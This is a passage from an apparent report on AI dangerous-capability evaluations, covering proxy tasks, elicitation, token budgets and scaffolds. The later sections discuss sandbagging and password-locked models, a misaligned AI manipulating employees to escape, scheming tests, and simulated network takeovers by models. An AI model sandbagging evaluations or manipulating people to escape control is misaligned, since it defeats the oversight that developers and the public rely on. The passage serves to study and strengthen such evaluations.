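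These scores suggest that models know more than what is in textbooks. But a VCT question gives the model a written description of the problem that includes the relevant facts. In a real laboratory, the novice has to notice that something is wrong, recognise which details are worth reporting, and then carry out the advice. Bryce Cai of SecureBio acknowledges in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the test is limited to single exchanges, with no follow-up.

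The three-step chain shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the middle step, with its 0.05 chance of success, is laboratory work, and that it takes both knowing what to do and being able to do it by hand. The two sides could split that 0.05 differently:

| | Novice's chance of knowing what to do | Novice's chance of doing it by hand | Whole attack, if a model supplies all the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
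| Knowledge is the limit | 0.1 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Manual skill is the limit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8% |

The model would get the same VCT score in both rows, because the test doesn't measure the numbers in the second column. The score therefore can't show whether novices would succeed, as Brent and McKelvey's supporters argue, or be stopped by a lack of manual skill, as sceptics argue. The sceptics have better evidence from a laboratory trial that found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, though that trial has its own limits.

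A failure on the VCT would be open to the same dispute. In the first row, a model that could supply none of the knowledge would leave the attack's chance of success at 4%, while perfect help would have raised it to 40%, so the failure would be very informative. In the second row, the failure would rule out at most a doubling. Ho and Berg read such benchmarks in the same one-directional way as Righetti, which seems fair for novices who would depend on the model for troubleshooting. For an expert who can already troubleshoot, a failed VCT may be irrelevant.

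### When the limit moves

Even if evaluators identify the limiting skill correctly, it may not stay the limit. If the third step of the chain had a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.9, the attacker would start with a 0.9% chance of success, and the second step, at 0.05, would still be the worst obstacle. A model that raised the second step to 0.5 would bring the total to 9%. The third step would then matter most, because perfect help with it would multiply the chance of success by five, while perfect help with the second would only double it.

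Testing each new model in isolation can mislead developers. Suppose a new model fails the test of the second step but is excellent at the third. It looks safe if the attacker has no other help, but if an older, publicly available model can already do the second step, the attacker can use both. Evaluators therefore need to account for the tools available now when they estimate the success rate of each step in the chain, and revise those estimates when the tools improve.

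Laboratory skill could stop being the limit in the same way. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, responded to the objection that equipment and materials are the "true" bottleneck. It replied that automation, outsourcing and community laboratories might remove that bottleneck, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get round it. The second reply is also a problem for the arithmetic above, because it means the steps are not independent, so a model that seems to help with only one step may also help with another.

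Developers have begun to test whether models can automate laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory evaluation by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, with harmless organisms standing in for dangerous ones. A simulation leaves out many of the problems that arise in a real laboratory. If such systems worked outside simulation, though, an attacker would need less manual skill and more access to an automated laboratory. The obstacle would then be the people who decide which customers the laboratory serves.

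Rodriguez and colleagues expect the same in cybersecurity, where attackers would change their methods as stages of an attack became cheaper. They compare their collection of attacks to the basket of goods used to measure inflation, which needs regular updating because people change what they buy. Cai describes how SecureBio prepares for such changes in biology. It builds each test around one capability and combines the tests relevant to a given threat, so it can recombine them when the threat changes instead of starting again. This requires testing some skills before they limit any attacker, including skills that today's attackers could easily get elsewhere.

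## Choosing a proxy that is easier than the harmful step

Once evaluators know which skill limits an attacker, they need a safe proxy task that any model able to do the harmful step would pass. They often defend their choice by saying that the proxy is easier than the harmful step or necessary for it, and they treat these two different claims as the same.

Suppose a security firm wants to know whether a burglar could get into an office, and gives him a cheap padlock to pick. The padlock is much easier to pick than the lock on the office door, but he fails. He then gets into the office by breaking a window. The proxy was easier than picking the office lock, but he didn't need to pick any lock to get in.

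Now suppose the office has no windows and a single door, so he has to pick the lock. This time the firm tests him on a bank vault's lock. He fails again, then opens the office door in a minute, because it has an ordinary lock. The firm tested a skill he needed, but on a harder lock than the one he had to pick.

Failing a proxy test is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the harmful step requires the tested skill, and requires at least as much of it as the test does. If the proxy is only easier on average, most models that can do the harmful step might pass it, but the test would still be wrong about any that lack the tested skill and do the step another way.

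### Building the proxy from the real task

The most direct way to make an easier task is to take one component of the harmful one. If an attacker has to find a flaw in a program before exploiting it, a model that can't find flaws can't carry out the attack alone. That follows almost by logic alone, but the attacker might get the component elsewhere, for example by buying a known flaw. A model may also handle some examples of a component but not others, so the result can depend on which ones the evaluators pick.

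*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes networks trained on an artificial task with two layers. The lower layer computed five sums from a board of records, and the upper layer built on those sums. Networks trained on the upper layer had an average error on ordinary inputs more than thirty times smaller than the researchers required. But they had learned the lower layer only patchily, and they failed on some inputs that the researchers constructed. A network could therefore fail a test of the sums that happened to hit its weak spots, even though it does the whole task almost perfectly in ordinary use. These networks learned a single artificial task, so the result only suggests that language models might behave the same way.

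Evaluators can instead keep the whole task and remove obstacles from it. They might switch off the monitoring on a practice network, or tell the model which file contains the flaw. If they change nothing else, any model that can do the original task can also do the easier one.

Evaluators who simplify a task often add a new difficulty too. For example, a model that would normally type commands may have to operate the test program through screenshots. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 computer tasks, includes a travel-booking site with a pop-up advertisement that moves around the screen. People close it easily, but models click where it was in the last screenshot, and by then it has moved. A developer who used this site to test planning would record a failure unrelated to planning. Simplifying a task can also remove something that would have helped the model, such as a cooperative person.

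### Ranking tasks by how hard people find them

If the proxy isn't part of the harmful task, evaluators need another reason to think it is easier, such as expert judgment. *Safety case template for frontier AI* accepts expert estimates of how well a given attacker would do on the proxy tasks. Experts know what people in their field struggle with, but they may be poor judges of what a model will find hard.

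*Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) compares the difficulty labels given to network administration tasks in advance with models' scores on those tasks. Capable models routinely solved two of the three tasks labelled hard, and scored between 0.98 and 1.00 out of 1 on one of them. On the third, which involved finding the smallest non-redundant set of address blocks, most of the locally run models scored below 0.20. Some weaker models also failed tasks labelled easy. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.10 and 0.33 on two of these tasks, which involved comparing items. The researchers concluded that the reasoning operation a task required mattered more than its difficulty label.

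Human completion times are less subjective. *OSWorld 2.0* had two annotators time each task and estimate how long a skilled person would need, then compared those estimates with the average scores of five models. Of the tasks estimated to take more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the models, compared with 57.4% of those estimated to take between 30 minutes and two hours. Of the tasks under 30 minutes, 44.4% were hard and only 11.1% were easy. That last group was probably small, since four and one out of nine tasks would give those percentages. Even so, a developer who chose a proxy because people finish it in 20 minutes would have had little reason to expect a capable model to pass.

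Task length still predicts success fairly well. In the same tests, no model in the researchers' plot completed any task that took people longer than 163 minutes. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) reports an experiment with eight models and 120 tasks from six families, in which length was the number of actions in a reference solution. Within a family, the success rate fell by 43.1 percentage points from the shortest task to the longest (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 58.1). The researchers caution that length may not be the cause, but the result suggests that ordering tasks by length is more reliable when the proxy and the harmful step are the same kind of work.

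Length can also make an easy proxy too hard. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) discusses an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that models' results on long coding tasks were consistent with a constant risk of failure at each subtask. If a task has $n$ subtasks and the model succeeds at each with probability $p$, its chance of finishing is

$$p^n$$

A model that gets 95% of subtasks right would finish a proxy with 20 of them only 36% of the time, but it could still complete 95% of the time a harmful step consisting of one equally difficult subtask. Newer models do better on long tasks than this calculation predicts, but their success still drops faster than people's as tasks get longer. A long, tedious proxy may therefore understate a model's ability even if every part is simple.

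Evaluators can also get human baselines by having people attempt the proxy, which replaces an expert's guess with a measured success rate. If some of those people also attempt a safe version of the harmful step, evaluators can see whether anyone who fails the proxy still completes that version. This gives good evidence about which task is harder for people like the volunteers, but not about which is harder for models.

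The cyber template starts with the least demanding threat model, a choice that also relies on a human ranking, this time of whole attacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* acknowledges another gap, since AI might also make attacks larger or more frequent. A model that teaches a beginner nothing might still let an expert run a hundred attacks at once, and evaluators would miss this if they tested only whether the model improves the beginner's skill.

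### Why the order can change for a model

A person who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add, because they learned addition first and have used it ever since. So if someone can't add, we can safely infer that they can't solve differential equations. This inference depends on how people learn, so it may not hold for models, which learn differently.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) compares the problem to giving a dog a written intelligence test. The test may work well for people, but a dog would score zero despite having some intelligence, partly because it can't read. Evaluators who give a model a test designed for people have to ask whether the model could fail for some equally irrelevant reason.

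*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on tedious tasks that economists use to make people exert effort in experiments. The models scored 100% on addition, which economists have traditionally treated as demanding, but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid, which is less demanding for people. Anyone who used counting zeros as an easy proxy for addition would wrongly conclude that these models could not add.

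Models also differ in which tasks are easier for them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests seven models on about 100 software engineering tasks. The scores of the top two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42. They differed by at least 40 percentage points on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 on six. A proxy that is easier than a harmful step for one of these models might not be easier for the other.

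Barnett and Thiergart think a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they don't think anyone can yet rigorously justify even that ordering, because researchers have no good way to show that one ability must come before another.

Evaluators can better defend the claim that a proxy is easier than the harmful step if the two differ in one measurable respect. Burden uses mazes as an example. Evaluators can report the largest maze a system solves reliably, rather than the share of a set of mazes it solved. If a system's success falls steadily as mazes grow, its failure on a medium-sized maze is decent evidence that it would fail on a large one. Evaluators could do the same with the size of a practice network or the number of steps in a procedure. They would still have to check that the harmful step isn't easier in some other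 respect.

### Testing for a general skill instead

Some harms are hard to imitate even in part. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) consider an AI system that pursues its own aims inside the company that developed it and manipulates employees into helping it escape. They adapt the inability argument to this threat and divide the argument into direct and indirect versions.

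To argue directly that a model can't manipulate people, evaluators test it in scenarios that resemble the real situation and show that it fails. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example of a suitable standard, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. If attempts are independent, meeting this standard takes about 4,600 consecutive failures per task. Few developers could afford that many attempts, because realistic tests of manipulation need human participants.

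For an indirect argument, evaluators show that the model lacks a general skill it would need. Dassanayake and colleagues propose three:

- situational awareness, or knowledge of what the system is and where it is running;
- strategic planning, which includes adapting a plan after setbacks;
- theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, and how they will react.

Tests for all three already exist, and many don't need human participants. Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme successfully was also largely indirect, because it relied on the model's poor results on tests of stealth and situational awareness.

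Dassanayake and colleagues recommend direct arguments where possible. They consider indirect arguments weaker because those also depend on the assumption that the list of skills covers every way the model could carry out the attack. They also warn that strength in one skill may make up for weakness in another. A model that understands people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. This is a bigger problem for their framework than they suggest, because if one skill can substitute for another, neither is strictly necessary, and a low score on only one can't rule out the attack.

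*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an argument can go wrong. In the experiment, OpenAI's o3 model and human volunteers played a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows nine facts about the proposals, four of which the target doesn't know. The target should switch to the persuader's choice if the persuader reveals the right two facts, but should prefer a different proposal if the persuader reveals everything. In the harder version, the persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants by asking.

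The target was at first a computer program that changed its choice only for good reasons and never volunteered information. Later, Moore and colleagues replaced it with people, who either acted on values the researchers had assigned to them or used their own. The persuaders' success rates in the harder version were:

| Target | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 6% | 29% |
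| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% |

Random disclosure would succeed at most about 10% of the time. When the targets were people, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, although its leads in the second and third rows were not statistically significant. When the persuaders could see what the target knew and wanted, o3 beat the human persuaders by 66% to 35% with assigned values and by 94% to 54% with the targets' own values. Both differences were significant. An evaluator who saw only the first row might conclude that o3 lacked the theory of mind needed to persuade anyone.

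The transcripts suggest how o3 managed this. In the harder version with assigned values, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or wishes only 0.4 times per game, but it revealed 4.4 facts, compared with 1.9 for human persuaders. Human targets could volunteer what they wanted to know, and may have gone along with the persuader when two options were equally good for them, whereas the program always kept its original choice in a tie. Moore and colleagues had made the task harder for o3 by using a simpler, perfectly rational target.

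The samples were small. In the experiment with assigned values, the researchers excluded 182 of 413 games because the target's opening choice didn't fit those values, which left o3 with 43 games in the harder version. The targets in that experiment also almost never ended up with a worse option than the program would have chosen, so o3 was mostly informing them, not tricking them. Getting a volunteer to choose a policy in a game is also very different from getting an employee to break security rules. Still, the results show that a model can persuade people after failing a test of a skill that seems essential to persuasion. It is also unclear which skill o3 lacked. Moore and colleagues point out that it may have failed with the program because of poor planning or memory, or because the program was an unhelpful partner.

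### Trying the proxy on a harmless stand-in

Nobody can safely check whether models that can do the harmful step would pass the proxy. Evaluators can instead check whether models that can do a harmless stand-in pass it, choosing a stand-in as close to the harmful step as safety allows. For a cyberattack, this might be a complete break-in to a replica network. Running the stand-in on every new model would be too slow and expensive, but evaluators could run it once on a range of existing models to find out how far to trust the cheaper proxy.

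The numbers in this example are invented. Evaluators give 20 models both the proxy and the stand-in, and try equally hard to get good results on each.

| | Passed the proxy | Failed the proxy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the stand-in | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Could not do the stand-in | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The proxy is easier than the stand-in, since 11 models passed it and only 8 did the stand-in. But 2 of those 8 failed the proxy, so passing it isn't necessary for doing the stand-in. The share of capable models about which the proxy would have falsely reassured the evaluators is

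$$\frac{2}{8} = 25\%$$

Only the 8 capable models should count towards the error rate. Dividing by all 20 would give an error rate of 10%, and adding another 20 models too weak to do either task would halve that to 5% without improving the proxy. The measure that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, the share of variation in results that a proxy accounts for, has a related weakness. It counts both false alarms and false reassurance, although false reassurance is much more dangerous.

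Evaluators can use the 25% as an estimate of how often a dangerous model would fail the proxy. In the earlier invented example, this rate was 5%, and a model that failed had a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. With a rate of 25%, that chance would be 2.8%.

Eight models are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 8 runs from about 3% to 65%. Even if all 8 had passed the proxy, the true rate of false reassurance could plausibly be as high as 31%. To be 95% confident that it is below 5%, evaluators would need to see 59 capable models all pass. There may not be that many, and versions of the same model tend to share weaknesses. The estimate applies to the real harm only if the stand-in resembles it in the ways that affect a model's performance.

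With so few models, evaluators may learn more from finding out why the two failed. *OSWorld 2.0* uses the records of each attempt to separate cases where a model reached the difficulty and failed because of it from cases where it never got that far, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut. If the two models never reached the part of the proxy that tests the skill, evaluators can remove whatever stopped them. If they reached it and failed, but then completed the stand-in some other way, the proxy has missed a route. Evaluators then need a second proxy for that route, and should try both proxies on models that they didn't use to find the problem.

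## Drawing out the model's best performance

In this invented example, evaluators give a model 50 proxy tasks and it passes 6, a score of 12%. The developer has promised stronger safeguards if the score reaches 30%, so the model appears to be well below the threshold. Somebody then reads the 44 failed attempts and finds that only 18 failed because the model got something wrong. In 6 others, the model had the right answer but wrote it in a form that the automatic grader couldn't read. It refused 8 tasks, and on the remaining 12 it reached its text limit while still working.

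The 6 misread answers were passes, which brings the score to 24%. If the model could also do the 8 tasks it refused, the score would be 40%. If it could do the 12 that were cut off as well, the score would be 64%. So far the evaluators know only that the model can do at least 24% of the tasks, so they can't claim that it is below the threshold.

METR's March 2024 guidelines on elicitation sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and a small change that fixes it on one task fixes it on nearly all others. Examples include refusals and bugs that cut off the instructions. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. METR also recognises trade-offs, where a fix for one task causes problems on another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but if evaluators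 tell it to check less, it may make more mistakes on other tasks.

Evaluators first work on a set of practice tasks, then run the real test. If a spurious failure turns up in the real test, they fix it and rerun the task, or count it as a success. They count a real failure as a failure, provided they tried in good faith to remove that kind of failure during practice. METR suggests recognising spurious behaviour by asking whether an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it, and whether the model keeps erring in the same direction. A model that always leaves the last part of a task for somebody else would meet both conditions.

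METR lets evaluators stop practising once they have dealt with the five biggest causes of failure, even if new ones keep appearing. That is a reasonable way to limit their workload, but fixing a sixth cause might still make a substantial difference. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

### Remedies, cheapest first

| Why a capable model fails | What evaluators would notice | Remedy |
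|---|---|---|
| The test or the copy of the model is faulty | Scores well below published ones | Repair it and rerun |
| Refusal | The model declines, or denies having a tool that it has | Use a helpful-only model |
| Poor instructions or answer format | Sensible work marked wrong | Rewrite the instructions, fix the grader |
| Too little text allowed | Attempts cut off; scores rise with the allowance | Raise the allowance until scores level off |
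| Too little training on such tasks | The same clumsy mistakes after the other repairs | Fine-tune the model, meaning train it further |
| Sandbagging | Scores out of line with similar tasks or earlier models | Fine-tune on good solutions and look for a jump |

The first row is easy to forget. A company that hosts a model may run a compressed copy or limit how much text the model can take in, so two hosts can offer the same model with different abilities. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, recommends comparing a few early results with the developer's scores and investigating any large gap.

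Evaluators who rewrite instructions need to set some tasks aside, because instructions tuned to one set of tasks may work badly on others. As rules of thumb, the Network suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for a first look, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. In a small test of 50 tasks, that might leave only 12 for the final score. A model that can do 30% of such tasks would pass one or none of the 12 about 9% of the time, and evaluators could mistake it for a much weaker model.

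It is hard to say in advance how far down the table evaluators should go. *Safety case template for frontier AI* bases the effort on the attacker's sophistication. Modest elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, while a sophisticated one calls for the best methods known. Against a sophisticated attacker, it proposes that evaluators repeat rounds of prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning until no spurious failures remain and further work brings diminishing returns. They would also watch public leaderboards for techniques they had missed.

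Evaluators can't assume that an elicitation method that worked before will work again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found elicitation methods inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks, so it standardised its own experiments. METR recommends running the whole procedure on a familiar model to check whether the score comes out as expected. It also treats a low success rate on easy tasks as a warning that the elicitation is faulty.

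### How much text the model may use

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are typically a little shorter than a word. A model working on a hard task uses tokens as it plans, issues commands, reads the results and tries again. Evaluators usually cap the total to save money. Until late 2025 the cap rarely mattered much, because models tended to lose track of what they were doing on long tasks and wasted any extra tokens.

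AISI and the company Irregular used their private cyber tasks to test the caps. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

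As an illustration, AISI says that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or

$$\log_2 25 \approx 4.6$$

doublings, each worth about 5.4 percentage points. A developer whose threshold was 20% would reach opposite conclusions at the two budgets.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked beyond cybersecurity. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. In half the attempts, the model learned whether each answer it submitted was correct. The table shows the models' average gain when the budget rose from the usual published level (the upper end, if it was a range) to the largest tested.

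| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

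Budgets matter in software even though the gains there were small. Evaluators already used large budgets, so McFadyen and colleagues measured only the effect of the last part of the increase. Over the wider range from 1 million to 10 million tokens, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks. HealthBench scores, by contrast, hardly moved when the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

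AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. This fits the results on Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether their answers were correct and 8.3 when they didn't. Evaluators should therefore give a model the feedback an attacker would have. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out quickly whether a step worked, while someone working with cell cultures may wait days.

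Extra tokens also help newer models more than older ones, so a cap that was generous last year may be too tight now. On its shorter cyber tasks, AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For the best models, this was roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour figure is shaky, because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026. A simpler example comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always succeeded on five of the six longest tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and on all six without the cap.

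### Telling when the scores have levelled off

If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the rise over the last doubling of the budget. If $y$ is the score and $B$ the largest budget, the slope is

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below 1 as level. Suppose a model scores 20% with 5 million tokens and 23% with 10 million. The slope is 3 divided by 0.301, or about 10, so the evaluators have stopped too early. To count as level, the score would have to rise by less than 0.3 points over that last doubling.

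Even a level curve shows only that more tokens don't help under the conditions of the test. The model may have reached the limit of its ability, or it may be stuck because it has no way to keep notes or misunderstood the task. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, so they don't treat a level curve as proof that a better scaffold would fail too.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets, where almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

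Stopping there is a mistake when arguing that a model lacks a capability, although it makes sense for an evaluator who wants good value. Suppose a $10 attempt succeeds one time in ten, and a $40 attempt succeeds two times in ten. Each success costs $100 on average with $10 attempts and $200 with $40 attempts, so evaluators following the rule would test at $10. An attacker who can afford $40, and may get only one chance before someone notices, would spend the $40 to double the chance of success.

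### A simulated attack in 32 steps

A limited token budget can hide much of what a model can do on AISI's practice network, "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to a simulated company network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

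No model completed a takeover with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped at 10 million, a developer could have reported the lack of complete takeovers as evidence that the models could not complete one.

The network has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI doesn't claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company. But the lack of defenders helps an argument that a model is incapable, because it makes the proxy easier than the real attack.

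Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a second practice network built around industrial equipment. AISI found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview improved because the model had changed, so the improvement doesn't prove that AISI had failed to draw out the earlier version's best performance. But the April failure was out of date within weeks, even though the model's name was the same.

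McFadyen and colleagues checked whether progress on "The Last Ones" had levelled off at 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off at a low score, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score.

### One million tokens for an RNA design task

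Budgets also matter in biology, at least for work that a model does on a computer. In an automated test, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 one million tokens, a graphics processor, and two hours of tool use to analyse and design RNA sequences. People given the same task were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The test was a small part of the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon.

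A million tokens cost about $50 at the price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model. Outside reviewers estimated in September 2026 that a scientist qualified for the task earns $150 to $250 an hour. The value of one person's time was therefore between

$$2 \times \$150 = \$300 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3 \times \$250 = \$750$$

which is 6 to 15 times the cost of the tokens. The reviewers put the ratio at 2 to 10. To bring it down to 2, the model's attempt would have to have cost at least $150, and renting a single graphics processor for two hours would normally add only a few dollars.

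The true gap may be wider than 15. The $50 figure is based on charging every token at the full rate, but an agent uses many of its tokens to reread earlier work, and companies usually charge much less for text a model reads than for text it writes. AISI's cyber attempts, which had a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

Evaluators need to know how many tokens this kind of task takes, rather than aim for equal spending, because a model might do in $5 what takes a person a day, or need $5,000 for something a person does in an hour. In software and cybersecurity, AISI finds that models use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, and millions on tasks that take an hour. If RNA design is similar, a task that takes a person two to three hours would need several million tokens, and Mythos 5.1 had one million. Nobody has shown that the pattern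 holds in biology, and on HealthBench more tokens didn't help at all. But designing sequences on a computer, with tools for testing ideas, is more like programming than like answering medical questions.

Anthropic could check whether a larger budget raises the score by running the task again with 2, 4 and 8 million tokens. Larger budgets matter because the threat model is a well-resourced team, which would be very unlikely to stop after spending $50. The largest run would cost about $400 at the full rate, which is within the range of what one person's time costs. If the score stayed level, the original result would be much stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability.

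### Doing better than the attacker

Evaluators may object that they already get more out of a model than most attackers could, partly because they may have spent years learning how to get good work from such systems. This objection is strong when the attacker is an amateur, and Barnett and Thiergart allow for it in their exception for misuse by people.

To check the reply, evaluators can compare their own labour and skill with the attacker's. Five specialists who work full time for four weeks put in 800 hours. A lone amateur who spends 15 hours a week for a year puts in 780. The hours are about equal and the specialists are much more skilled, so their failure is good evidence that the amateur would fail too. But a state that assigns 50 full-time specialists for 48 weeks has 96,000 hours, 120 times as many as the evaluators, so the same failure is only weak evidence that the state would fail.

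Evaluators have to spread their budget over many tasks. AISI, for example, makes five attempts at each of the 71 short cyber tasks in its suite, which at $10 an attempt comes to $3,550 for one model. An attacker with the same money could spend all of it on a single target. Evaluators also have to finish before the release date, whereas an attacker can keep going for as long as the model is available.

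Attackers can also copy better methods from others. No evaluation team can match the combined efforts of everyone who experiments with a popular model. If one of those people publishes a better scaffold, the amateur can download it. Evaluators can download it too and repeat their tests. If the model does much better, the developer can then restrict it, unless its weights are public.

For a model with public weights, evaluators have to assume that attackers will fine-tune it for the harmful task. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models, training one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. Both did worse than o3, a model available only through OpenAI, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. This is much better evidence than a test of the model as released would be, but it depends on OpenAI having trained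 the model at least as well as an attacker would and having been right about o3.

### When the model itself is the concern

Comparing teams of people doesn't help when the threat is that a model will cause harm by itself. Evaluators then have to establish an upper limit on what the model might do once it is in use, including things it never did in the test. They need a reason to think that it wasn't performing below its ability, whether on purpose or not.

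A model may underperform for reasons that aren't strategic. It may avoid dangerous subjects even after training to remove refusals, or do a task the way a person would when another method would work better for it. Helpful-only training probably removes a general reluctance, because such reluctance would show up in many of the training tasks, but the training might not remove sandbagging that appeared only on the few tasks that mattered most. AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when told to, though that is different from doing so unprompted.

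The usual remedy is fine-tuning, in which evaluators train the model on good solutions to some tasks and see whether its scores jump on others. A low score after this training counts as evidence of inability only if the model also held back during training, the training penalised it for doing so, and the penalty was enough to change its behaviour. The solutions are often the weak point, because if people write worse ones than the model could, it may learn to imitate them and keep performing below its best.

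Researchers can test the remedy on models that they know have a hidden skill. In 2024 experiments, researchers trained language models to perform like weaker ones unless the instructions contained a password. Fine-tuning the models on a few good solutions, without the password, was often enough to restore the hidden skill, and training on one skill could restore others. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good solutions to train on. METR's guidelines suggest using such a password-locked model to check an evaluation procedure. If evaluators can't recover a skill that they know is there, they shouldn't trust their failure to find one in a new model.

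A successful recovery is less conclusive. The researchers had deliberately trained the models to hide their abilities, and a model that learned to sandbag during ordinary training might do so in a way that is harder to undo. They also knew how well each model performed with its password, so they could tell when they had recovered its full performance. Evaluators testing a new model have no password and no known best score for comparison.

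## Giving the model the tools and access an attacker would have

Good instructions and a large token budget won't help a model that lacks a tool the task requires. The best-known example is Naptime, the scaffold that sharply raised GPT-4 Turbo's score. Glazunov and Brand (2024) built it at Google Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, and used it to rerun tests that Meta published earlier that year.

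Meta had shown the model a program's source code and asked for a single input that would break it. The model couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or revise an input that almost worked. Naptime let the model reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps. The table shows average scores out of 1 for a single attempt on tests involving a common kind of memory error.

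| | Meta's set-up, rerun | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 |

Both scores in the bottom row come from the same model, so the jump between them isn't due to a newer model. But the scaffold wasn't enough by itself. Going from GPT-3.5 Turbo in Meta's set-up to GPT-4 Turbo in Naptime raised the score by 0.70. Changing only the model raised it by 0.01, and changing only the scaffold raised it by 0.03. The other 0.66 appeared only when Glazunov and Brand combined the two. They think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use a complicated set of tools. An evaluator who tried Naptime only on GPT-3.5 Turbo might have decided that scaffolds hardly matter.

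Even the 0.04 was probably too low, because the instructions never said that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over twenty attempts, and they expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly. But GPT-4 Turbo's 0.02 overstates its performance, because the scoring gave partial credit and all of the model's successes without Naptime were partial solutions.

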